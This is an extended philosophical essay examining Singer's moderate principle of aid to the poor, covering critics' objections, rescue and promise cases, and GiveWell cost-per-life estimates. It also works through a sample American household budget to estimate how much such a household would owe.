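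Miller's view and the moderate principle still differ over what to judge. Miller judges dispositions, so a purchase is wrong only if it shows that the buyer cares too little. This lets him avoid the problem of endless small sacrifices without choosing a period over which to add them up. The forward-looking version of the cumulative reading is very close to his view, since it measures a sacrifice by what someone would lose by always helping in situations of a certain kind. But a man who donates only to impress his neighbours may satisfy the moderate principle without having the concern for others that Miller requires. A kind woman who means to donate but keeps putting it off fails the moderate principle. Miller could say that her delay shows a weaker disposition than she thinks she has, but people do forget things they care about. Judging what she does is more useful if we want to know whether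 a child will get a bednet.

Slater likes the move to dispositions despite his objections. He suggests treating beneficence as what Kantians call an imperfect duty, which requires us to make other people's ends our own but leaves us some choice about when and how to help. Sometimes refusing to help would amount to abandoning that commitment, and he thinks this explains what is wrong with his traveller and his Helmsley. He admits that the result is imprecise.

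### How far should we trust ordinary judgements?

Robson's main criticism is that Miller relies on ordinary moral thinking without showing that it is reliable. Ordinary thinking once supported slavery. Consumer culture also distorts our sense of what we need, so that someone who goes from twenty-five shirts to twenty may feel a loss when his life is hardly any worse. And if seven in ten people in rich countries began giving a tenth of their incomes to the poor, giving that much would soon become part of ordinary morality. Robson argues that unless we can be sure today's ordinary morality is better than that one would be, the fact that a judgement is ordinary can't make it right.

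He adds that Miller misdescribes the argument he attacks. Singer asks readers to accept a few ordinary judgements and then uses them to overturn others. He never promised to leave the rest of ordinary morality unchanged, so showing that his argument would change it is not enough to refute him.

Robson tries to show how reflection might change a reader's mind. Two parents are discussing how to save for private universities that cost tens of thousands of dollars a year when a starving man knocks and asks for food. They ought to feed him, and Robson thinks thoughtful parents would then see their savings plan differently and might divert part of it to other starving people. This is plausible, but it doesn't count strongly against Miller, because Robson allows that the parents may still save a substantial sum, and Miller agrees that most affluent people should give much more than they do. Similarly,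 Robson concludes that the father of the well-dressed girl should give "at least some" of her clothing money to the poor, which Miller's principle could also require.

Elsewhere Robson argues that once people know the facts, ordinary thinking will either favour the dying children in Mali over the daughter's clothes or deserve to be rejected as unreliable. This argument assumes its conclusion. Miller thinks that informed and reflective people would still let the father buy the clothes, and their disagreement with Robson is not enough to show that they are wrong.

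The example of slavery shows that common opinion can be badly mistaken, but not which common opinion is mistaken here. Singer's readers also rely on their own judgement when they find his principle undeniable. One of them may then learn that, applied to each purchase separately, the principle forbids every restaurant meal for life. She can reasonably doubt either the principle or her right to the meals. Her belief that she has a right to the meals is more suspect because she has something to gain from it, though the principle may have seemed undeniable only because she hadn't yet thought about applying it repeatedly. If she counts her sacrifices together, she may be able to keep both beliefs.

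Doubts about our ordinary moral judgements don't necessarily support giving more. In *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, Davis (2024) argues that our intuitions about aid are poor evidence, and sketches a minimalist view on which people are obliged to contribute only if they have voluntarily taken on that obligation. Robson has to stop short of this view, since he wants readers to distrust their intuitions about their daughters' wardrobes but still trust their intuitions about the starving man at the door.

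## Does the principle ask too little?

Miller thought the moderate principle asks too much, but Singer came to think it asks too little. In his 1977 postscript, Singer called it "too weak" because people who sincerely believe that fashionable clothes matter morally could use it to avoid giving. The importance reading partly answers this objection, since it lets us say that such people have misjudged how much clothes matter.

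The principle has more serious trouble with losses that are correctly judged significant. Breaking an arm or losing most of one's savings is a significant loss, so the moderate principle doesn't require anyone to accept either to save a child's life. Yet many people would say that a passer-by ought to accept at least the broken arm.

### Breaking a promise to save a child

The promised lunch in Pomona College's notes excuses the rescuer only if every promise is morally significant, however little depends on it. A more important promise is harder to dismiss. Suppose a father has promised his daughter, whom he has let down before, that he will be at her graduation, and he will miss it if he stops to save a drowning child. His absence will hurt her badly, and the ceremony will not happen again. That loss is plausibly significant even on the importance reading. It counts even though it is mostly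 hers, because Singer's condition covers "anything morally significant", not only the helper's own losses. The moderate principle therefore doesn't require the father to stop, though almost everyone would say that he must.

Someone might reply that the promise no longer binds him. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon 2025) applies this test to promises. A person in desperate need of help could reasonably object to a rule that made promises binding whatever happened. But nobody could rely on a promise that lapsed whenever breaking it would benefit someone else more. The rule that avoids both objections releases us from a promise when breaking it is the only way to help someone in serious need. Scanlon doesn't think we can say in the abstract exactly how serious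 the need must be.

On this account the father does nothing wrong by missing the ceremony. His daughter is still hurt, though, and under the moderate principle her hurt matters whether or not he has wronged her. Scanlon contrasts his view with the British philosopher W. D. Ross's, on which a promise creates a "prima facie duty", one we ought to carry out unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Ross called the kinds of act that matter in this way "morally significant". If Singer had meant the phrase in Ross's sense, even the lunch would excuse the rescuer.

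The cost of a rescue can also be hard to define for other reasons. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* argues that a duty to assist depends on three kinds of cost, relative to the agent, to the recipient and to an ideal. Someone who breaks a promise may lose almost nothing by it, so a principle that counted only the helper's losses would require the father to stop. But it would also require him to save the child even if he had to sacrifice something that mattered a great deal to someone else.

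Scanlon suggests that another person's need may not release us from a promise unless it would be wrong to ignore that need if we had made no promise. The moderate principle implies that ignoring the child's need would be wrong, since without the graduation the father would lose only clean clothes by helping. To conclude that he must miss the graduation, however, we have to weigh the child's need against the promise, and the moderate principle doesn't involve comparing harms with sacrifices.

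### A broken arm and an expensive car

In *How Much for the Child?*, Barry and Øverland consider increasingly large sacrifices to find the point at which one becomes too great to demand. They think you must accept an unwanted haircut or a kick in the leg to save a child's life, and probably the loss of a finger, unless you are a pianist or otherwise need all your fingers. But if a crocodile in the pond would take your leg, they think you may stay out. To set aside the risk that the crocodile would kill you, they imagine a traveller who comes to a hospital in the desert, where a surgeon can save a dying child only with a serum made from a human limb. They think the traveller may refuse to give a limb even though nobody else can supply one.

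Anyone who must give up a finger to rescue someone must surely also accept a broken arm that heals in a few weeks. Both losses are significant by ordinary standards, so the moderate principle doesn't require these rescues, which even critics of Singer regard as duties.

Cars are a less certain example. Most people condemn Bob, who lets a child die to save the Bugatti that holds his retirement savings. They also condemn Unger's other driver, who leaves an injured man at the roadside to protect his leather seats. This driver isn't rich, the car is his one luxury, and cleaning up the blood would cost more than $5,000. If these losses are morally significant, both men had duties that the moderate principle doesn't explain.

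Barry and Øverland agree that Bob ought to sacrifice the Bugatti, but they think this is because he took an undue risk by putting his savings into something easy to damage or steal and leaving it parked outside. In a second case, Bob is banking online when he overhears his neighbours discussing their dying son. With one click he could pay for the boy's treatment, at the cost of most of his retirement savings. Barry and Øverland think he is permitted to decline. In a third case, Bob can divert an avalanche from a child only by sending it into the new house he has put his savings into. They think he need not do so if he would have to bear the whole loss himself.

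Undue risk is an odd explanation, because Bob gambled mainly with his own money when he bought the Bugatti, and it is hard to see why this should increase what he owes to a child he has never met. The child would lose just as much if Bob had invested prudently.

Barry and Øverland's other suggestion, cost sharing, is more promising. They suggest that we may be confident Bob must act partly because we think other people ought to compensate him afterwards, and they argue that those who wouldn't share the cost shouldn't blame him for refusing. If Bob can rely on getting his money back, he doesn't sacrifice his savings, so the moderate principle requires him to act. A society that compensated rescuers well would therefore enlarge the duty to rescue without anyone adopting a stronger principle.

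Raising the threshold for significance would make the principle require more rescues, but it also creates problems. Barry and Øverland consider counting a sacrifice as significant only if it leaves an important need unmet. Giving up leather seats would then not be significant, but neither would giving up a comfortable house, since most affluent people could meet their need for shelter in a basic flat with one or two bedrooms. It is far from obvious that they all have to move into one. Another option is to call a loss significant whenever it is more than morality can demand. The principle could then never require too little, but it would tell us only that we must help unless morality doesn't require us to.

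### One child or a thousand

Suppose a lock-keeper can stop a flood only by reaching into machinery that will break his arm. The moderate principle doesn't require him to do it, whether the flood would drown one child or a thousand, because a broken arm is no less significant when it saves more people. Sidgwick described an ordinary duty to help when the sacrifice is small compared with the benefit, and that duty would clearly require him to save the thousand.

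The lock-keeper has to break his arm to save even one child, and he can then save the other 999 with no further loss. The moderate principle therefore doesn't require him to save the first child, even though his injury amounts to only a trivial thousandth of a broken arm per child saved. If he had already decided to save one, the principle would require him to save them all.

The limit on what we must sacrifice doesn't rise with the need, which looked like an advantage when the objection was that morality demands too much. Because of this, Noggle's would-be guitarist may keep his lifelong dream, however many people the price of his lessons could save from blindness. Anyone who wants the limit to rise for the lock-keeper has to explain why it shouldn't rise for the guitarist. Woollard's distinction between a crisis that involves us personally and a continuing need might explain this, but it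 would have to justify a very large difference in what we owe.

### "If" and "unless"

None of these cases refutes the moderate principle. It requires us to help if we can do so without a significant sacrifice, so a counterexample would be a case in which the sacrifice is insignificant but we have no duty to help. The father, the lock-keeper and the owner of the Bugatti all face significant losses. A person can accept the moderate principle and also hold that these three must act anyway, as Singer would have held on the basis of the strong principle.

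Singer's wording partly explains why readers take the principle to limit our duty. He introduces it with "if" but later restates it with "unless", so that we have a duty to help unless helping would mean a morally significant sacrifice. Logically, this leaves open what we owe when the sacrifice is significant. In ordinary English, it suggests that we owe nothing, just as "no parking unless you have a permit" suggests that permit holders may park. Pomona College's notes follow the ordinary reading, which is why the lunch date looks like a counterexample.

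Someone who gives this reply can't also rely on the moderate principle to protect people from excessive demands, because the reply leaves room for further duties, which may be as heavy as Singer thought. They also still have to work out what those duties are. But if the principle describes everything we owe to strangers, the lock-keeper is permitted to let a thousand children drown.

### Is there a good reason to stop short of the strong principle?

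Singer saw "no good reason" to prefer the moderate principle to the strong one. If the helper's losses and the child's count equally, it is hard to disagree, since a child's life is worth far more than the helper's arm. Scanlon points out that we usually discuss how demanding morality is from the perspective of those who would have to make the sacrifice. We should also ask whether the people who would otherwise die have sufficient reason to accept a rule that lets them die.

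A defender of a lower limit can argue that the two losses needn't count equally in the helper's decision. Arthur thought we are entitled to give extra weight to our own interests and purposes. In the postscript, Singer replied that this conflicts with the idea that impartiality or universalizability is part of the concept of a moral judgement. He referred readers to R. M. Hare for different versions of that idea.

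A judgement is universalizable if it applies the same rule to everyone in relevantly similar circumstances. Arthur's rule meets this requirement because it lets every person give extra weight to her own interests. Only a stronger requirement of impartiality, that each of us give everyone's interests equal weight, rules it out. Many philosophers accept universalizability without accepting this stronger requirement, so Singer can't rely on their agreement to defeat Arthur.

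Samuel Scheffler offered a reason for the permission. As *How Much for the Child?* explains, he observed that our concerns and commitments arise from our own points of view, independently of how much they would matter in an impersonal ranking. He thought morality should recognize this by giving people an "agent-centred prerogative" to pursue their own projects even when they could do more good otherwise. This is at least a reason to hold something weaker than the strong principle. It answers Singer's charge that we would be favouring our interests "simply because they are our own", since it appeals to a general fact about how people come to care about things.

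It doesn't support the moderate principle in particular, though. Suppose a person may count her own losses five times over. On the invented scale, a child's death is 100 and a broken arm might be 10. Her broken arm then counts as 50, so she must accept the injury to save one child. Losing a leg, at 60, counts as 300, so she may refuse. But she would have to give up the leg to save a thousand children, whose deaths total 100,000. These verdicts are attractive, but they come from a limit on sacrifice that rises with the harm prevented, while the moderate principle's limit stays fixed.

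Giving extra weight to one's own interests does much less to limit how much one must give when there is always another cheap opportunity to help. The donor in the earlier example spends $60,000 a year and could help people who live on $1,000. If she may count her own losses five times as heavily as other people's, she must still give until she is living on $5,000. Noggle's guitarist could keep his lessons only if he counted his own interests 10,000 times as heavily as other people's.

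Scanlon defends a limit without giving each person's interests a fixed extra weight. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined that Grey could give an organ to White, losing a few years of life but giving White many more. Parfit argued that Scanlon's theory makes this a duty, because White has a much stronger objection to a rule that lets Grey keep the organ than Grey has to one that makes him give it up. Scanlon replies that Parfit considers only this one case, whereas the theory requires considering what it would be like to live under the rule. Everyone is both a possible donor and a possible recipient. If White could claim Grey's organ because he would benefit more, a third person could later claim it from White. White's reason to want such a rule is therefore weaker than it first appears, and he also has reason to want secure control of his own body.

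The argument works well for organs because anyone may need one. It works less well for famine, since a Bengali refugee in 1971 had little chance of having to give up luxuries for a stranger in Britain. For the refugee, a demanding rule would have been almost pure gain. Scanlon's theory may therefore still demand a lot from affluent people, as the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford has argued. Scanlon admits that it tends towards the most demanding requirements.

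Davis doubts that a limit based on how much a duty requires us to sacrifice can be principled, and discusses an example of Judith Thomson's. Thomson imagines that she is dying of a fever and that only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's hand will save her. She has no right to have him fly from the West Coast to touch her. She finds it "a rather shocking idea" that rights should fade as they become harder to respect, so she resists the thought that she would have a right if he only had to cross the room. Davis concludes that we should accept either a very demanding duty or none.

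But Davis also describes a distinction that makes a limit look less arbitrary. Some reasons can justify an act without requiring it. The chance of a wonderful holiday may justify spending a year's savings but doesn't require it. Saving a stranger's life might justify giving up a leg but require accepting no more than a broken arm. Davis thinks a stranger's interests justify even great sacrifices but never require any. Someone who thinks they require at least getting one's clothes muddy should expect that requirement to end at some level of sacrifice. This explains why there may be a limit, but not where it falls.

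### Principles in between

In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Singer's later test is whether a sacrifice is "nearly as important" as the harm it would prevent. This test is more demanding than it sounds. *How Much for the Child?* suggests applying it by asking what a third person should do if she could prevent only one of two losses. If she could save either one person's life or another person's hand, she ought to save the life. She should still save the life even if the alternative were to save one hand each for several people. A hand is therefore not nearly as important as a life, and a leg surely isn't either. The test would therefore require the traveller at the desert hospital to give up a limb, just as the strong principle would.

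Scanlon's Rescue Principle, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is closer to the moderate principle. It says that we must prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, if we can do so by making "only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice". A broken arm probably counts as a moderate sacrifice, but losing a leg doesn't. Scanlon wanted the principle to take account of earlier sacrifices so that its demands would not be unlimited. This matches the cumulative reading. Like the moderate principle, it leaves open what we owe beyond its limit. That limit isn't obviously higher when we could save a thousand children instead of one, because Scanlon tests principles by the objections of individuals, and none of the thousand has more to lose than a single child would.

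Scanlon also thinks a person can do something other than help every time or refuse. Someone who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised might find even easy rescues a burden. Whether or not the burden ever excuses her from a rescue, she has a duty to work towards a better arrangement, such as a fence or a lifeguard. The moderate principle can support this, since writing to the council takes little effort and might prevent several deaths.

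Barry and Øverland's own principle requires us to prevent something very bad if the sacrifice is moderate "relative to what is at stake for the other person". It requires less of us when the harm is smaller, so losing a finger may be a moderate sacrifice to save a life but not to save someone else's finger. Their wording doesn't settle how the principle applies when many people are at risk. If we compare our sacrifice with what each child stands to lose, it makes no difference that there are a thousand children, but if we add up their losses, even losing a leg is a small sacrifice.

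One defense of the principle relies on an imagined contract between people who don't know which of them will need help. They want to be safe, but also free to live their own lives. If the contract demanded more than a moderate sacrifice, people would keep away from accidents to avoid the duty, and everyone would be less safe. This is a good reason to limit how much people must sacrifice to rescue someone nearby. It is a weaker reason to limit what they must give to famine relief, because an affluent person can't escape that duty by taking a different route home.

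Robson calls his proposal a Moderate Principle of Sacrifice, but he reaches it by revising the strong principle. His first revision exempts things of overridingly high nonmoral value, such as the *Pietà*. The second limits the duty to serious suffering, so that a middle-class American needn't pay to fix a slightly painful chipped tooth for a middle-class Nigerian. Robson worries that Singer's version would have donors suffer seriously to relieve suffering that isn't serious. The strong principle doesn't require this, though, because the donors' serious suffering would be more important than the suffering it relieved.

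The third revision replaces lack of food, shelter and medical care with severe need of any kind. Robson argues that people in a very oppressive state may have a stronger claim to help than poor people in a well-run democracy. The third revision also requires the harm to be "very bad". Under the fourth revision, donors should take a long-term view of the help they give.

After the third revision, Robson's principle resembles the one in *Rich and Poor*, with a threshold for the harm and a limit on sacrifice that rises with the harm. It remains very demanding, because people must keep giving until giving more would cause serious suffering to themselves or their dependents. It is unclear whether he would require someone to sacrifice a leg to save a life. His principle requires it, since a leg is less important than a life, but his conclusion lets people stop before they suffer seriously.

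The table shows which sacrifices each principle requires. "No" means only that the principle itself doesn't require the sacrifice. The first row uses the importance reading, and the extra-weight row uses the fivefold figure above.

| Principle | Miss a promised lunch to save one child | Break an arm to save one child | Lose a leg to save one child | Lose a leg to save a thousand children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
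| Moderate principle | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scanlon's Rescue Principle | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| *How Much for the Child?* | Yes | Probably | No | Unclear |
| Extra weight for one's own interests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robson | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Nearly as important" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong principle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Theron Pummer argues in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) that other people's needs give us reasons that can require us to help, but that the sacrifice involved and our interest in running our own lives can make it permissible not to. He doesn't look for a single limit on sacrifice. On this approach, missing a promised lunch is too small a sacrifice to excuse anyone from helping. A broken arm might be enough, but it is a much weaker excuse when a thousand lives are at stake than when one is.

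Pummer also argues that even when we may choose not to help at all, it is often wrong to help less if we could help more without a greater sacrifice. In a case from the philosopher Joe Horton, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. You may do nothing, but it would be wrong to lose your arms and save only one child. The moderate principle also implies that saving only one is wrong, because once you have accepted the loss of your arms, saving the second child requires no further sacrifice.

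Awkwardly, this seems to imply that a person who won't save both children ought to save neither, since doing nothing is permissible and saving only one is wrong. Pummer answers that saving only one is conditionally permissible, meaning permissible given that you aren't going to save both. The same reasoning applies to gifts beyond what duty requires. A donor who was permitted to keep her money may still act wrongly if she gives it to a charity that saves one life when another would save two for the same amount, unless she has a good enough reason to prefer the first.

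## How much would the principle require of an affluent person today?

GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose figures Singer used in 2016, publishes the best-known estimates of what it costs to save a life. In an explanation that it last updated in November 2025, GiveWell (2021) gives average costs for four charities, based on the grants it directed to them from 2022 to 2024.

| Charity | What it provides | Cost of each | Cost per life saved |
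|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A supplements for a child | $2 | $3,500 |
| Malaria Consortium | A full course of malaria medicine for a child | $7 | $4,000 |
| New Incentives | Vaccination of an infant who would otherwise have missed it | $146 | $4,500 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | A bednet | $6 | $5,500 |

The Against Malaria Foundation has to deliver about 900 bed nets for each life saved, at $6 per net and $5,500 per life saved. That is twice as many nets as the 2016 figures implied.

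GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally. Costs vary even within one charity. Under two grants GiveWell made in March 2024 for Malaria Consortium's medicine, treating a child cost $6 and saving a life around $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, while in Togo the figures were $12 and $6,500. GiveWell (2017) explains that its estimates involve guesswork because staff have to estimate how much worse a program will do outside the favorable places where researchers tested it, and decide how much raising a poor person's income is worth compared with preventing a death.

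Estimates of the cost of saving a life have tended to rise as they were checked more closely. GiveWell quotes a passage from *The Life You Can Save* in which Singer discusses a calculation by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who thought that every hundred nets delivered would save one child a year. If a net costs $10 and lasts five years, that comes to $200 a life. Singer pointed out that nobody knew how many of the nets people used. GiveWell's present figure for nets is more than 25 times as high.

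### Did the aid cuts of 2025 change what a gift can do?

In early 2025 the United States government froze foreign aid payments, ordered organizations to stop work and ended projects, some of which later resumed. GiveWell's staff at first feared cuts of 90 percent. By April the damage looked less severe, but they cited forecasts that American aid for global health would fall by about half in fiscal year 2026.

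Cuts like these leave more people in need. They can also make a private gift more valuable, because it may keep open a good program that would otherwise close. According to GiveWell, 25 of the grants it approved in 2025, totaling about $53 million of the $418 million it approved that year, went to urgent needs that the cuts had created. GiveWell estimated that its grants that year did on average 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, giving cash to very poor people. It had generally been willing to fund anything above eight times the benchmark.

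Large private donors have since lowered the value of an extra dollar again. By May 2026 GiveWell had lowered its threshold from eight times the benchmark to six. In July the funder Coefficient Giving raised its support for GiveWell's recommendations that year to $1 billion and warned other donors, in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), that extra gifts would achieve less than in the previous couple of years. In November Reid (2026) announced further commitments on the same scale in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

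A grant that barely meets the new threshold does a quarter less good per dollar than a grant that barely met the old threshold. If the cost of saving a life changes in proportion, saving one through a grant at the new threshold would cost a third more, which would raise the $5,500 figure for nets to about $7,300.

Donors still have plenty to do. Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund, and notes that malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, more than in 2015. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) estimates that the charity could use $4 billion to $5 billion in new funding over six years. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* reports that more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, and that most of these deaths are preventable.

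### One household's budget

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025), the average American household had an income of $104,207 before taxes in 2024 and spent $78,535. The table breaks down that spending by the bureau's categories. The third column gives the part of each that seems trivial on the importance reading. Those amounts are guesses, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

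| Category | Spending | Trivial part | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $26,266 | $1,000 | Some furnishings and gadgets |
| Transportation | $13,318 | $1,500 | A plainer car would do the same job |
| Food | $10,169 | $1,300 | A third of the $3,945 spent on eating out |
| Personal insurance and pensions | $9,797 | $0 | Security in old age matters |
| Healthcare | $6,197 | $0 | Health matters |
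| Entertainment | $3,609 | $1,200 | A third, leaving favorite pastimes alone |
| Cash contributions | $2,292 | $0 | The household already gives this away |
| Apparel and services | $2,001 | $1,000 | Half, for clothes that replace wearable ones |
| Education | $1,569 | $0 | Schooling matters |
| Miscellaneous | $1,218 | $0 | Largely fees and other unavoidable costs |
| Personal care | $978 | $300 | Some products and treatments |
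| Alcohol | $643 | $300 | About half |
| Tobacco | $352 | $0 | Very hard for a smoker to give up |
| Reading | $125 | $0 | Too little to matter |
| **Total** | **$78,535** | **$6,600** | |

The trivial part, $6,600 a year, is 8.4 percent of the household's spending and 6.3 percent of its income. If saving a life costs $3,500 to $5,500, this amount would save an average of 1.2 to 1.9 lives a year, or 48 to 75 over a working life of forty years. At the higher marginal cost of $7,300, it would save an average of 0.9 lives a year.

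On the cumulative reading, the family also has to ask whether losing all these things together would be significant. It would eat out less often, drive a plainer car and wear its clothes for longer, but it would keep its home, pension, health care and most of its entertainment. The total loss hardly seems significant for a family with this income. It is about 0.09 on the logarithmic scale invented for the earlier example, just under the limit of 0.1.

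The estimate is least certain for the largest expenses. Housing and transportation take up half the budget, but the table counts almost none of that spending as trivial. If a fifth of it were trivial, the total would rise to about $12,000, or 11.5 percent of income. A family that is moving anyway might lose little by choosing a smaller home, while a family that had to leave its neighborhood and the children's school would lose a lot. Someone who applies the principle honestly will therefore find it easier to cut small expenses this year and reconsider the large ones when the lease ends or the car wears out.

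The $6,600 figure is for an average household. Many poorer families have nothing trivial left to cut, and rich ones could cut far more. Average spending and income have also grown since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) reports average spending of $81,905 and income of $110,847. The same share of that spending would be about $6,900.

The $6,600 does not depend on the cost of saving a life, so the household owes the same amount whether its money saves two people or one, as long as the money still prevents something very bad.

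### How does this compare with what campaigners ask for?

In *The Life You Can Save*, Singer suggested a standard of about 5 percent of income for people who are financially comfortable, with higher rates for the very rich. He wanted a standard that many people would meet, though he thought most of them ought to give more. The best-known alternative is a flat 10 percent. Influenced by Singer's essay, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. The organization's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reports that 11,083 people have taken its 10% Pledge.

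| Standard | Yearly gift on an income of $104,207 | Share of income | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer's 5 percent | $5,210 | 5% | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Trivial spending in the table | $6,600 | 6.3% | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| 10% Pledge | $10,421 | 10% | 1.9 to 3.0 |
| Trivial spending with a fifth of housing and transportation | $12,000 | 11.5% | 2.2 to 3.4 |

Both campaigners' figures fall within or close to the range that the moderate principle gives for this household, which is some evidence that the principle isn't extremely demanding on the cumulative reading. A rising scale fits the principle better than a flat rate, because giving a tenth of their income could leave someone on a low income without heating but would deprive a millionaire of almost nothing that matters.

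Only part of the average household's existing $2,292 in contributions counts towards these totals. The category includes alimony and gifts to churches and colleges as well as famine relief, and many of those payments don't prevent anything very bad.

### Does a duty to help mean a duty to donate?

A household that can spare $6,600 doesn't necessarily have to give it to an aid agency. Luczak argues that Singer's best-known arguments and the moderate version are all invalid, meaning that their premises could be true and their conclusions false. The moderate version combines the moderate principle with the premise that donating is a way to prevent very bad things without significant sacrifice. But people can also do this by helping in person, starting a charity, giving blood or bone marrow, pressing for better economic policies, or working on climate change. The premises leave open which of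 these options they should choose.

Singer's argument in *Practical Ethics* avoids the objection because its conclusion is only that we ought to prevent some extreme poverty. To reach the conclusion that we ought to support aid agencies, Luczak adds the premise that we ought to help in the most effective way, and then rejects it. Luczak's first reason is that the premise sounds utilitarian, so it doesn't belong in an argument that Singer addressed to everyone. The second is that it would cut people off from commitments that make them who they are. Someone who has devoted herself to reforming unjust economic institutions, for example, would have to drop that work whenever a charity could relieve more suffering with the same resources.

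Luczak is right about the logic, but the gap in the argument is smaller than it looks. The moderate principle applies to each very bad thing we can prevent, so preventing one doesn't cancel the duty to prevent another. A woman who spends her Saturdays lobbying for debt relief could still help to save a child with the money she is about to spend on a coat she doesn't need. The principle requires her to do both, unless she has already given up as much through lobbying as she can without significant loss. On the cumulative reading, her time counts along with her money, so a dedicated campaigner may owe no money at all, but this doesn't excuse someone who could campaign and doesn't.

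The moderate principle doesn't need Luczak's extra premise either. Abandoning a cause central to one's life is a significant loss, so the principle never requires it. For people without such a cause, Pummer's weaker rule is enough: if two ways of helping require the same sacrifice, we need a good reason to choose the one that does less good. This usually favors giving money over volunteering. A lawyer who takes home $200 an hour can earn enough to save a life in 18 to 28 hours, and few volunteers could achieve as much in that time.

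The principle still requires affluent people to use the money and time they can spare without significant loss to prevent very bad things. For most people, the easiest way to do that is to give to an effective charity. Luczak arrives at a looser duty to do some real good that we can justify, even if it isn't the most we could do. Singer had already allowed for other ways of helping in 1972, when he said he would sympathize with someone who thought campaigning was more important than giving, though he doubted that "preaching what one does not practice" would be very effective. In his postscript he added that the argument covers long-term development as well as emergency food, and that aid should take whatever form works best.

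### What if aid doesn't work, or reform matters more?

General doubts about foreign aid often concern loans to corrupt governments or projects that nobody evaluated, so they don't carry over easily to vitamin A supplements. GiveWell's estimates could still be far too optimistic. But if saving a life cost ten times as much as GiveWell estimates, between $35,000 and $55,000, the household's $6,600 a year would still save someone every five to eight years. The moderate principle would still clearly require giving up some restaurant meals and clothes to prevent a death that often. To escape the duty, a skeptic would have to show that these programs do almost no good or that they do serious harm.

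Another objection is that charity treats symptoms. Luczak cites Thomas Pogge and Paul Gomberg among critics who think that relying on charities may reinforce the global economic structures that keep people poor. The political theorist Gwilym David Blunt worries about the power of charities and their donors to make decisions that the people they help cannot control. His concern gained some support in 2025, when officials in Washington stopped health programs whose patients had no vote there.

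These are good reasons to give some money and effort to reform, and the moderate principle allows it. If campaigning for fairer trade or better public health systems prevents more deaths than bednets, a donor should pay for campaigning. GiveWell makes some grants to promote policy change. But nobody can say with much confidence what a $6,600 contribution to reforming the world economy would achieve, and children are dying of malaria this year. The two aims do not usually compete, because a child who sleeps under a net can benefit from a better government later.

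The complaint would defeat the case for giving to charities only if the gifts strengthened unjust institutions enough to cause more deaths than they prevented. Even then, the household should spend its $6,600 on a better way to help. If Pogge is right that affluent people help to harm the poor, they also owe the poor something as a matter of justice, and buying new clothes is even harder to defend.

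### Would the consumer society disappear?

Singer thought that if people followed even the moderate principle, the consumer society would slow down and might disappear. He considered this desirable because he believed the consumer society had distorted its members' goals, and he noted that some economists, as well as conservationists, were questioning the value of economic growth.

If all 136 million American households gave up $6,600 a year on average, they would redirect about $896 billion, or 8.4 percent of consumer spending. The average household would still spend about $71,900 a year, close to the $72,973 it spent in 2022, before allowing for inflation. A fall of that size within a single year would be a severe shock, but people spending that much would still live in a consumer society. Singer's prediction that the consumer society would "slow down" is therefore plausible. For it to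 "disappear entirely," people would have to count much more of their spending as trivial, or follow the act-by-act reading, on which they must go on giving until almost nothing is left.

Charities could not use that much money on their present programs, since it is roughly 2,100 times what GiveWell directed in 2025. Saving all the young children who die each year in poorer countries, about 4.3 million, would cost about $24 billion at $5,500 each, less than 3 percent of the total. The real cost would be much higher, because charities would prevent the easiest deaths first and some deaths are not preventable, but even ten times as much would be only about a quarter of the total. Cash grants could absorb the rest, since $1,000 a year for each of 800 million very poor people comes to $800 billion. But the cheapest ways of saving lives would run out long before every household had given up its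 trivial spending, and people giving later would need to look for other very bad things to prevent.

The economic effect depends partly on where the money goes. Under Keynes's "paradox of thrift", when everyone tries to save more in a slump, shops can sell less, incomes can fall, and people may end up saving no more than before. Donations differ because someone spends them on nets, nurses or food. A closer parallel is Germany's reparations after the First World War, which also required a country to send large sums abroad. In 1929 Keynes argued that Germany would have to cut its prices and wages to export enough to pay them. The Swedish economist Bertil Ohlin replied that the countries receiving the money would have more to spend and would buy more goods. If Ohlin's reasoning holds for gifts, some of the donated dollars would return as orders for medicine and machinery, but if Keynes's does,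 the donor country would face a harder adjustment.

Either way, some people would lose their jobs while the economy adjusted, including waiters, shop assistants and garment workers in Bangladesh. A seamstress's destitution is as bad as anyone else's, so the moderate principle has to count it as morally significant. That is a good reason for a country to change its spending gradually, but a weak reason for one person to buy a coat. Usually only a few dollars of a $100 coat reach the people who sewed it, whereas a good charity can spend nearly all of a $100 gift on people at least as poor.

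Singer worried that a country might raise less by giving 40 percent of its national product than by giving 25 percent. This would happen only if the extra giving left the economy more than 37.5 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is a larger loss than in the Great Depression, when American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Slower growth could eventually have this effect. If giving at the higher rate cut annual growth from 2 percent to 1 percent, then after 48 years the country would be giving less each year than if it had given 25 percent all along.

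Singer noted that a society could give so much that its economy slowed and its total aid fell, but he called this question academic because Western societies generally thought 1 percent of national product an acceptable level of aid. The question also doesn't affect how much one household should give while few others are giving much. The household's $6,600 is about one part in 1.6 billion of American consumer spending.
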